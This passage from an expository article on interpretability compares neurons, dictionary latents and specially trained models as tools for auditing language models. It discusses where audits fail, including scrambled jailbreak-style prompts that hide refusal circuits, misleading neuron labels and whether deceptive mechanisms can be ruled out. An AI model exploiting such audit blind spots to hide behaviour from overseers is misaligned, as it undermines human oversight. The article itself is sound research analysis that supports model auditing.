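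The other problem is that they used "neuron" for any coordinate of the model's vectors, whether or not it followed a nonlinearity, as they explain in a footnote. Their "neurons" therefore included coordinates of the residual stream, where the architecture gives no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. So we can learn little about neurons in the usual sense from the low ratings in the table.

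### Attribution graphs

Tracing a circuit through SAE latents can also produce a circuit too large to handle, because a latent is usually a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, tries to avoid this problem by using a transcoder, a dictionary that predicts the output of an MLP block from its input. One can then trace from latent to latent without going through the neurons.

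Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this with cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{(\ell' \to \ell)}\, a^{(\ell')}$$

where $a^{(\ell')}$ holds the activations of the latents at layer $\ell'$. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with about 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the researchers substituted a transcoder with 10 million latents for all the MLP blocks at once. The result agreed with the original model's top prediction about half the time, on prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

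That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular answer, so for each prompt they added the missing error back in. They also fixed the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, and the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. An attribution graph shows these contributions.

The errors appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect later nodes but receive no inputs, so an explanation that leads back to one stops there. For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues reported a replacement score of 61%, the share of the influence running from the prompt to the output that avoided error nodes. They also reported a "completeness score" of 0.80, the share of the input to important nodes that came from something other than an error. This is a third meaning of "completeness". A perfect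 score is 1, and higher is better, unlike with the circuit score.

The errors can hide what an auditor wants to know. In one example, someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a program to steal passwords, scrambling some of the letters in the request, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. They weren't surprised, since the prompt was unlike the text they had trained the transcoder on. But people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts on purpose.

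Ameisen and colleagues also compared their latents with neurons, and the latents did much better. But they first set every neuron activation below a chosen threshold to zero, because stronger activations are easier to interpret. This also discards part of what the model computes. Arora and colleagues pointed out that nobody had reported the simpler comparison, which keeps every neuron and applies the same gradient-based tracing.

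### Reading neurons in the right place

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test with Llama 3.1 8B. They used four kinds of sentence, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". For each kind, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the circuit and 40 others to score it. The dictionaries came from Llama Scope, a published collection, and had eight times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. As before, the dictionary circuits could include error nodes, each of which is a vector of 4,096 numbers in this model.

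Their first change was to read the neurons before the down projection. Earlier work had used the MLP output, which comes after that projection. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller for the same scores and closed much of the gap with SAEs.

A simple example shows why the difference can be so large. Suppose a single neuron determines whether the verb is singular or plural. A circuit built from neuron activations needs only that one node. In the MLP output, the neuron's contribution is a vector with 4,096 coordinates. If the vector's squared length is spread evenly across them, 41 coordinates capture 1% of it and 2,048 capture half. A sparse computation can therefore need a large circuit in output coordinates.

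Arora and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the activations have a privileged basis and the outputs don't. The importance scores fit this. They were more spread out for MLP activations than for outputs, with more extreme values at the top, so the highest-scoring neurons accounted for more of the behaviour.

### A better way to find the important neurons

Even so, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than latents. Arora and colleagues suspected that the method for choosing neurons was the cause. That method, integrated gradients, requires several passes through the model, and its estimates can be noisy in deep models. They replaced it with RelP, which they developed at the same time as another group and which needs only one backward pass.

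RelP simplifies the model when calculating gradients. It holds the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of the nonlinearity constant. Swish can be written as $z$ times $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and RelP fixes the second factor. A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two sentences, multiplied by the gradient in this simplified model.

Gated neurons need one correction. Take the neuron from the earlier example, whose two inputs are 2 and −3. Swish gives 1.76, which is 0.88 times 2, so the activation is

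$$0.88 \times 2 \times (-3) = -5.28$$

To divide this activation between the two inputs, we multiply each input by its gradient. With 0.88 held fixed, each input gets −5.28, so the total is −10.56, twice the actual activation. This happens because doubling both inputs would quadruple their product. RelP therefore halves the gradients, so that each input gets −2.64 and the sum is correct. Without this step, importance scores would double every time a path passed through an MLP block.

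With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap between neurons and latents closed. RelP helped latents trained on MLP outputs only slightly and didn't help residual-stream latents. Arora and colleagues used the simplified model only to choose the neurons and calculated the final scores on the original model, so the simplification can't have inflated the scores.

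The circuit contains less than 0.05% of the model's neurons. The dictionary circuits also had the advantage of error nodes, each of which counts as one node but contains thousands of unexplained numbers. Neurons matched the dictionary circuits without error nodes, which they don't need because the neuron basis leaves no error.

### How far the result extends

The pattern held when Arora and colleagues chose circuits without using the paired sentences, and when they set ablated neurons to zero. They also repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Moving from MLP outputs to activations again made circuits about 100 times smaller in the 2B model, and neurons performed about as well as latents in both models. A wider dictionary made little difference.

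*MIB* (2025), a benchmark by other researchers, gives some outside evidence about RelP, but not about the neuron basis. One of its two tracks tests methods for locating the attention heads and MLP blocks that matter for a task, treating each as a whole. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on this track and got an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the better version of integrated gradients and 0.08 for an older, simpler gradient method.

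The benchmark's other track tests which units best capture a specific variable in a model's computation. SAE latents did no better than the plain coordinates of the hidden vectors. Those coordinates should be a weaker baseline than true neurons, so this is a bad result for the dictionaries. A supervised method did best, but it learns a direction from labelled examples of the variable, so it is less useful to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

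I think the result for subject-verb agreement is convincing, but the task is very easy because the sentences are short and follow templates, and the answer depends on one word. The nodes in the neuron circuits were all in MLP blocks, so the attention heads, which carry the subject's number to the verb, presumably ran as usual. The comparison also used ordinary SAEs. I would like to see neurons compared with cross-layer transcoders on the same model and tasks.

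A list of neurons also doesn't explain how they work together. Arora and colleagues studied the connections too, starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 connections between them. They needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%, which is too many for anyone to read.

### From Dallas to Austin

The capital-city question from earlier shows what a researcher can do with a neuron circuit. Ameisen and Lindsey's group had already used transcoders to study how a Claude model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. In their account, the model first identifies the state as Texas and then retrieves its capital. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained for chat.

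They traced back from the model's five highest logits and kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of the logits' total, which gave the 257 neurons mentioned earlier. They sorted 23 of these by hand into six groups, and these matched the steps in the Claude study: "Dallas", "state", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups, all except "state", changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. A single neuron in the "say a capital" group had a surprisingly large effect. Turning it up or down could switch the top answer between the capital and the state on most of the 50 questions.

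This is good evidence that the groups do roughly what their names suggest, but weaker evidence that they explain the answer. Changing a group can change the answer even when many other neurons are also necessary, and the six-part explanation leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons.

The individual neurons also fit their groups less closely than the labels suggest. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". Both could plausibly contribute to the answer, but someone who read their descriptions without knowing the question probably wouldn't connect them with Dallas or Austin.

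The researchers first removed 12 neurons by hand, each from a different layer. These neurons appeared at many text positions in every dataset the researchers traced, so they seemed to carry nothing specific to the task. Removing them makes sense for studying how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. An auditor trying to rule out a dangerous feature can't do the same, because a neuron that is always active contributes to every answer, including any dangerous ones.

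### Small circuits still have to be read

Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better ways to group neurons and better automatic descriptions. Their descriptions came from Choi and colleagues (2024), who had one language model write 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron. A second model tried to predict the neuron's activations from each candidate, and they kept the one with the best score.

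Such descriptions can miss what a neuron does in arithmetic. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, and looked for neurons that mattered only when the answer ended in a particular digit. They found at least one for every digit. For sums ending in 1, the best neuron had an AUROC of 0.999, which means there is a 99.9% chance that it scores higher on a random sum ending in 1 than on a random sum that doesn't. But its automatic description was about the word "and" before lists. Another neuron, for sums ending in 7, had a description about years such as 2017 and 1797.

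The descriptions may be accurate for ordinary text, where additions are rare, but someone who read them all would not learn that these neurons do arithmetic. A neuron that helps with something dangerous in a few unusual contexts could have an equally harmless-sounding description.

Latents have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several of their own when they relied on examples from ordinary text. They took one latent to mean "the sum ends in 5", when it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found the mistake because addition is simple enough for them to check every case, and they wondered how much worse their labels must be for something like refusals.

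In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the interpretation of neurons. Descriptions of neurons usually rely on the text immediately around the token where the neuron fires, but in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. So ADAG instead describes a neuron by how much each prompt token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each of the model's likely next tokens. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and a language model then describes each group.

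The researchers compared these descriptions with those of a human expert on eight groups from the Dallas circuit. Another language model used each description to predict the group's values, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. The human and automatic descriptions scored about the same for the inputs (0.78 and 0.77), but the automatic ones scored higher for the effects on the output (0.81 against 0.65). However, the automatic system could pick the best of 20 attempts, which must have helped.

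ADAG also reproduced the Dallas result without anyone choosing neurons by hand. It sorted the neurons into 64 groups, one of which it labelled "Dallas Texas". Turning that group off reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the other groups had little effect on their own.

A more practical test used a prompt about medical advice that an earlier study had found automatically. An impatient user calls the model's earlier advice ridiculous, mentions five leftover pills and asks for quick help. The model sometimes recommends taking all five at once. ADAG traced 150 variations of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. The researchers then turned groups off or doubled their activations, and had another model judge 50 replies each time. Without these interventions, 28% of the replies were harmful.

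| Automatic label of the group | Neurons | Harmful replies, group off | Harmful replies, group doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The top two rows are impressive. Turning off 13 neurons roughly tripled the rate of harmful advice, and their label gives a good idea of why. The second group responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt, and its contribution rose and fell with the rate of harmful advice across the variations. Without looking inside the model, it would be hard to guess that this word mattered so much.

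The last two rows are more worrying. Judging by its label, the "medication safety deflection" group should protect users, so turning it off should have made the model more dangerous, but doing so eliminated the harmful replies. Turning off the "unsafe pill advice framing" group should have made the model safer, but the rate of harmful replies doubled. Across the different prompts, each group's contribution did vary with the rate of harm in the direction its label suggests. The labels proved misleading only when Arora and colleagues changed the activations. An auditor who relied on the labels would have kept the wrong one of these two groups.

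## Can a model be trained so that its neurons are readable as well as complete?

The neurons with misleading labels came from an ordinary model that was not trained to make its neurons readable. A developer could instead train a model so that each neuron has one simple role. The list of neurons would still be exact, because the sum over neurons holds for any weights. Researchers have partly achieved this in small models, using a very large amount of compute.

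### Early attempts

Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that they could easily remove superposition, the overlap between features, from their toy networks by penalizing the size of the hidden activations. But the networks avoided overlap by dropping the less important features, which raised their loss. To keep those features without overlap, a network needs more neurons, most of which will be inactive on any given token.

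This is why they thought mixture-of-experts models might need less superposition. An ordinary transformer computes every neuron on every token, so most of the compute used on a rarely active neuron is wasted. A mixture-of-experts model runs only a few of its blocks on each token, so extra, specialised neurons require less compute.

In the same year, another paper led by Elhage tried changing the nonlinear function. The softmax linear unit multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a softmax over the whole layer:

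$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

With two neurons and inputs of 4 and 1, the activations are 3.81 and 0.05, so the stronger neuron suppresses the weaker one almost completely. If both inputs are 4, each activation is only 2. Spreading a feature over several neurons therefore weakens it, so training should push the model toward using one neuron per feature.

More of the neurons became readable, but the models predicted text less well. The researchers recovered the performance by adding a normalisation step after the nonlinearity, which probably brought back some of the superposition. Normalisation rescales the whole layer to a standard size, so when every activation on a token is tiny, the next matrix still receives a full-strength signal. The network could therefore carry additional features in patterns of small activations, which don't show up in the examples that activate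 a neuron most strongly.

### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the weights instead, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. A weight set to zero could return if a later step made it large enough. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

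A neuron with so few connections can read from only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which the paper calls channels, and write to only a few. If a concept were spread over 50 channels, every neuron that used it would need 50 weights. Giving the concept one channel takes far fewer weights.

In an ordinary model, the residual stream and the vectors inside attention heads have no privileged basis. Sparse weights give them one, because a rotation would fill a sparse matrix with nonzero weights. It is therefore reasonable to read individual attention channels as well as individual neurons.

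The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in a block and set the others to zero. They include a table, with no sparsity limit, that scores every possible next token from the current token alone. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each one has an obvious meaning. None of this creates a reconstruction error, because the restrictions are part of the model rather than a description fitted to it later.

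### Circuits small enough to draw

To see whether the models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to one residual channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between them. The search gives every node a number and keeps the node if that number is positive. Otherwise it fixes the node at its average activation over the training text, which is mean ablation. It then adjusts the numbers to minimise

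$$\text{task loss} + c \cdot (\text{number of nodes kept})$$

where $c$ sets how much each node costs. (Keeping or dropping a node is a sudden step with no useful gradient, so the search borrows the gradient of a smooth curve.) The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

Circuits in the sparse models had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing just the circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance, so the circuits appeared necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

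The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. At the opening quotation mark, the first MLP block writes two signals to the residual stream. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

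A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head detects open brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far, and another head predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.05 in 40, which is less than the 0.1 that a single open bracket gives in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the full model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment above the list. They found that dense models of similar ability make the long-list mistake too.

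These predictions are better evidence for the bracket circuit than its score after pruning, because they concern the full model on inputs not used to find the circuit. An auditor would want to make the same kind of prediction about a dangerous behaviour.

Gao and colleagues started from a task in each case, though, which an audit of everything in a model can't do. They hoped that sparse models would eventually let people find circuits simply by following the weights. This looks feasible for the string circuit, whose main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, 9 of which the circuit uses. They thought the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task. Its six channels have 283 edges, and the simplified account leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 more edges. They took about a day to interpret each circuit by hand, and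 they had chosen the ones that looked simplest.

In the harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also helped with other things, though much less than in dense models. Other nodes carried information in how strongly they were active, so a label describing only when a node is on would be incomplete. One node in the bracket task had three meaningful activation levels, for tokens outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

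A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have individual meanings, far more than in dense models. It also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, which is fair because they do nothing. But if 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, at least 99.9% of the weights count as interpretable even if nobody understands any of the rest. The relevant figure for an audit is therefore the fraction of nonzero weights that are interpretable.

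### A readable circuit can be wrong

In 2026 a researcher repeated the OpenAI experiments with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the advantage was weaker and less consistent on the third. The circuits looked interpretable, but several further tests suggested that the pruned circuits were not doing what the full models did.

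One test compared a real task with a nonsensical one. The real task was to continue a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "he" or "she". In the nonsensical version, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Nothing in ordinary text would teach a model this rule, yet pruning found circuits of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task took about 10 nodes. The larger size is somewhat reassuring, but pruning had evidently built a mechanism from parts that the model uses for something else.

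A circuit for the real task was missing an important step. In the full model, an attention head attends to the earlier name. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to every token and still works, because the remaining nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Someone who studied only the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to attend to the name specifically.

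Individual nodes also changed meaning between the full and pruned models. One node activated positively on men's names in the full model and negatively on women's names in the pruned model. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model. For such nodes, a label based on the pruned model would describe the circuit accurately but would be false for the full model, which is the one people use.

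The last test used new inputs. In a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it couldn't have been relying on that shortcut alone. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched.

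Normalisation explains part of this. Suppose the full model's residual vector has size 100, including a component of 10 that points towards the right answer. Dividing by the size reduces that component to 0.1. If pruning leaves a vector of size 5 with a component of 1, the result is 0.2, so the circuit looks twice as strong as the full model although it retains a tenth of the evidence. When the researcher fixed the normalisation factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. On the two-name task, they then generalised better in the larger model but worse in the smaller one.

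These results don't show that the OpenAI circuits are wrong. The replication mostly set removed nodes to zero, because this gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. The researcher later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. The successful predictions about brackets also suggest that the bracket circuit captures something real about the model. The criticism applies to the pruning method, so sparse training may still be worthwhile.

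Gao and colleagues acknowledged that mean ablation, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with its average value, is an imperfect test. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test with two parts. The first replaces those nodes with values they took on other inputs, and the second swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. They found the first part much harder to pass than mean ablation, and their circuits passed the second only on some tasks.

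A researcher who works on a related method replied that the problem is general, because a search that can remove any nodes from a large network can choose ones whose effects cancel precisely. The researcher proposed removing random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, or subsets that an adversary has chosen to break the circuit, since a circuit that depends on a precise cancellation would then fail. The researcher also suspected, without having checked, that recent work on neurons in ordinary models has this problem. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by importance instead of searching for the set with the best score, so their circuits should be less exposed.

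An auditor can avoid some of these errors by reading each neuron in the full model, where the list of neurons is still exact. But the auditor loses the main benefit of pruning, which is having only a dozen nodes to understand.

### Why nobody trains large models this way

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Modern AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second with these circuits and about 60 trillion without them. When the nonzero weights are scattered through a matrix, the chip must either multiply the zeros too or use the slower circuits. Better software would help, but the researchers argue that no hardware could make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones.

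Sparsity also makes the models less capable. When the total number of weights is fixed, allowing fewer of them to be nonzero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, because those weights can be placed in more ways. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

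The models in the main experiments had between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, and up to 1.9 billion weights including the zeros. Llama 3.1 8B has over 500 times as many nonzero weights as any of them. In its abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still describes scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge. Gao and colleagues hope sparse models can reach the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but don't expect them ever to match the strongest dense models.

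They also return to the mixture-of-experts idea as a suggestion for future work. A sparse model that used only some of its weights on each token could have more nonzero weights in total, perhaps without bringing back superposition.

### Bridges to an existing model

Even if frontier models will always be dense, a sparse model might help explain one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a "bridge" between the two before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder $f$, which maps the dense model's activation to the sparse model's, and a decoder $g$, which does the reverse.

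Besides good predictions, training has two goals. The translated activations should be close to the real ones, and when a computation starts in one model and crosses a bridge to finish in the other, the output should match what the dense model would produce alone. A four-layer model has eight blocks, each of which can be dense or sparse, so there are 256 possible combinations. Training covered only those with a single crossing.

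In a first test, the researchers found the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type, changed it from double to single, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, they tried to make the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" as one beginning with "while", which should end in a colon. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply. Gao and colleagues describe the edits as at least partially successful. Both models had only four layers.

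The bridge brings back the problem that sparse training had removed. If $h^d$ is the dense model's activation and $h^s$ is the sparse model's, then

$$h^d = g(h^s) + e$$

and $e$ is zero only if the bridge is perfect. A complete list of the sparse model's neurons is exact for the sparse model, but it describes the dense model only up to this error. Gao and colleagues note that each bridge can be seen as a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's residual activations.

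A bridged sparse model is in one respect worse than an ordinary dictionary for auditing a dense model. A dictionary describes activations that the dense model computed, whereas the sparse model computes its own and may reach the same answer by a different route. Training also does little to make the sparse model reproduce rare behaviour, because such behaviour barely affects the average mismatch between the two models' predictions, just as rare features barely affect the variance a dictionary explains. An auditor could therefore correctly find that the sparse model has no mechanism for a rare behaviour, even though the dense model has one.

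The researchers suggest training a bridged model on a narrow but important set of texts, such as those on deception or refusals. This would take less compute and give rare behaviour more weight. They think it could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. As with specialised dictionaries, the auditor would have to know in advance which texts to include.

### Models built around named concepts

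Another approach makes the model express its predictions using concepts people have already named. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced an 8-billion-parameter language model of this kind, probably the largest so far, trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion model, so it fills in blocks of masked tokens instead of always writing the next one.

The model has 32 transformer layers, followed by a module that splits the final hidden vector $h$ into three parts:

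$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts. To teach the model these concepts, Guide Labs automatically labeled passages of the training text with the ones they contained. The second part, $\hat{u}$, is a weighted sum over 101,196 further concepts that the model learned without labels. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50. The residual $\varepsilon$ is everything else.

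The score of each possible output token is a linear function of $h$, so it also splits into three parts with no approximation:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k}^{\top} W_y + \hat{u}^{\top} W_y + \varepsilon^{\top} W_y$$

But the sum is exact only because the model calculates $\varepsilon$ as $h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$. The same method would make any dictionary exact, and error nodes use it. An auditor who read all 134,928 concepts would still not have examined the residual $\varepsilon$.

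How much does the residual matter? The technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in June 2026, measures the share of each score that comes from the concepts:

$$\frac{|\hat{k}^{\top} W_y| + |\hat{u}^{\top} W_y|}{|\hat{k}^{\top} W_y| + |\hat{u}^{\top} W_y| + |\varepsilon^{\top} W_y|}$$

The finished model averaged 87.6%, below the 91.9% Guide Labs had expected from experiments on smaller models, so the residual did not shrink as much as predicted. The measure also counts unnamed concepts and ignores cancellation between positive and negative contributions. If the named concepts contribute 5 to a score, the unnamed ones −4 and the residual 1, the concepts' share is 90%, but the total is 2 and the residual supplies half of it.

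Guide Labs found that deleting the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several standard tests. But training a smaller model without a residual sharply worsened its predictions. Its accuracy at choosing sensible endings for short passages levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual and 25% for guessing. Guide Labs therefore kept the residual, judging that a list of concepts with nothing left over would reduce the model's ability too much.

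The named concepts may also contain more than their names suggest. The technical report gives the example of a "sports" concept that carries hidden information about gender. The concept's contribution to the output would still be exact, but its label would be incomplete. Guide Labs tried to limit this by replacing the model's concept activations with the correct labels for part of training.

Steerling-8B is much closer to ordinary models in ability than the weight-sparse ones are. It averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for Llama 2 7B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B, both of which used more compute. This is possible partly because its concept module explains only the last step. If the model falsely answers "no" to a question, the module can show which concepts raised the score of "no", but not why those concepts were active. That depends on the 32 layers before the module, and Guide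 Labs states that it makes no claim about every neuron or attention head there.

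## What would it take to show that a dangerous feature is absent?

One good example is enough to show that a model has a feature. If a latent fires on text about nerve agents, and turning it up makes the model write about nerve agents, then the model represents nerve agents. This holds even if the researcher looked at only a hundredth of the latents. Absence is much harder to show, because the feature could be in any part of the model that the search missed.

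Let $D(u)$ mean that unit $u$ takes part in a dangerous mechanism. Presence and absence are then

$$\exists u\; D(u) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall u\; \neg D(u)$$

An auditor can prove the statement on the left by finding a single unit. To prove the statement on the right, the auditor has to check every $u$. If $u$ ranges over the latents of a dictionary, the statement can be true even when the model has a dangerous mechanism in the reconstruction error.

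In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doubts that interpretability can provide highly reliable safeguards, partly because it is hard to prove a negative. An auditor who finds no deception circuit may have missed one, and it is unclear whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough. He still thinks interpretability is worth using alongside other methods, all of which also have serious flaws.

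### What the argument needs

Suppose an auditor has read a list of units, found nothing dangerous, and concludes that the model has no dangerous mechanism. The conclusion follows only if all of these are true:

- The list covers the whole computation.
- A dangerous mechanism would show up in at least one unit on the list.
- Every label is right.
- The findings hold on inputs that nobody has tested.
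- The auditor has checked what the model uses a concept for, as well as whether it represents the concept.

A list can cover everything and still have no unit that shows the danger, as in the example of three features in two neurons. Labels can also be wrong even after careful work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example from small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Researchers published a detailed explanation of the networks' algorithm in 2023. Others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third group showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. These networks were far simpler than a language model, and experts had studied them closely.

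The requirement about use is needed because a capable model will represent deception whether or not it deceives anyone. The auditor needs to know which computations the concept affects, and that depends partly on attention patterns, which change with every input.

The table compares the three kinds of list on each requirement.

| Requirement | Neurons | Dictionary latents | Specially trained models |
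| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The list covers the whole computation | Exact for MLP blocks, but omits attention, embeddings and normalisation | Omits whatever is in the error | Weight-sparse models have readable units in attention too; Steerling-8B leaves a residual and omits its 32 transformer layers |
| A dangerous mechanism would show up in some unit | Not if it is spread over many neurons | Not if it is too rare or spread over several latents | More likely, but harder tasks still spread concepts over several nodes |
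| Every label is right | Cammarata estimates that 2–4% of poles are not yet understood | Some latents stay silent on text that fits their labels | Researchers have labelled a few circuits by hand, and named concepts can carry extra information |
| The findings hold on untested inputs | The sum does, but the labels may not | The error may grow on unusual text, and the labels may fail | The same as for neurons in weight-sparse models |
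| The auditor has checked how the model uses the concept | For a few behaviours | For a few behaviours | For a few simple tasks |

The great advantage of the neuron basis over a dictionary is that it is exact, but exactness mostly meets just one of the five requirements. It also helps with untested inputs, because the sum over neurons is exact for those inputs too, but it can't make the labels correct.

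### How much room small gaps leave

A dictionary that explains 90% of the variance may seem nearly complete, but its typical error is still about 32% as long as the centred activation. If the activation's distance from the mean is 10, the error has length 3.16. Suppose the model gets a token's logit by taking the dot product of the activation with a readout vector $w$ of length 2. The error changes the logit by at most

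$$|w \cdot e| \le \lVert w \rVert\,\lVert e \rVert = 2 \times 3.16 \approx 6.3$$

and it reaches this limit when it points along $w$. If the other logits stay the same, adding 6.3 multiplies the token's odds by $e^{6.3}$, which is more than 500. A token with a probability of 0.1% would go up to about 36%.

That is the worst case; an error in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically change the logit by about 0.1, and the odds by about 10%. But real errors aren't random. They contain some of the same kinds of content as the activations, so an auditor can't assume the change would be that small. To rule out a change larger than 0.1 from the error's length alone, the error could be no longer than 0.05. The dictionary would then have to explain 99.9975% of the activation's squared length on that token, whereas the curve fitted to the GPT-4 dictionaries with 32 active latents levelled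 off at about 80% of the variance.

The calculation also assumes that the activation goes straight to the logits. At earlier layers, the rest of the model can amplify the error. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced the residual stream of Llama-3-8B at one layer with a dictionary's reconstruction and tracked how far the model then drifted from its normal behaviour. The gap grew sharply within a layer or two when they did this at layer 4 or 8, but hardly grew when they did it at layers 24 to 30. They kept only the 64 largest latents on each token, whatever rule the dictionary normally used, which may have made the errors larger than necessary.

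Wrong labels are another way to miss a dangerous feature. Even if 99% of the labels for the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were right, about 4,600 would be wrong, and the auditor wouldn't know which ones. Spot checks can estimate the error rate well, but they are unlikely to find every mistake. If only one label is wrong, checking a random half of the neurons has a 50% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check about 436,000 neurons.

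Wrong labels would matter less if a dangerous mechanism used many neurons and the mistakes were independent. If each label had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all the labels in a group of 13 neurons were wrong would be $0.01^{13}$, or $10^{-26}$, so the auditor would almost certainly notice something. But labelling mistakes tend to have common causes. The neurons that helped Llama with sums ending in 1 and in 7 both had misleading descriptions, probably because ordinary text contains so little addition. If a mechanism is active only in rare situations, all of its neurons could be mislabelled for the same reason.

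Testing the model's behaviour directly also leaves room for rare failures. If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ on each token, the chance of never seeing it in $n$ independent tokens is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

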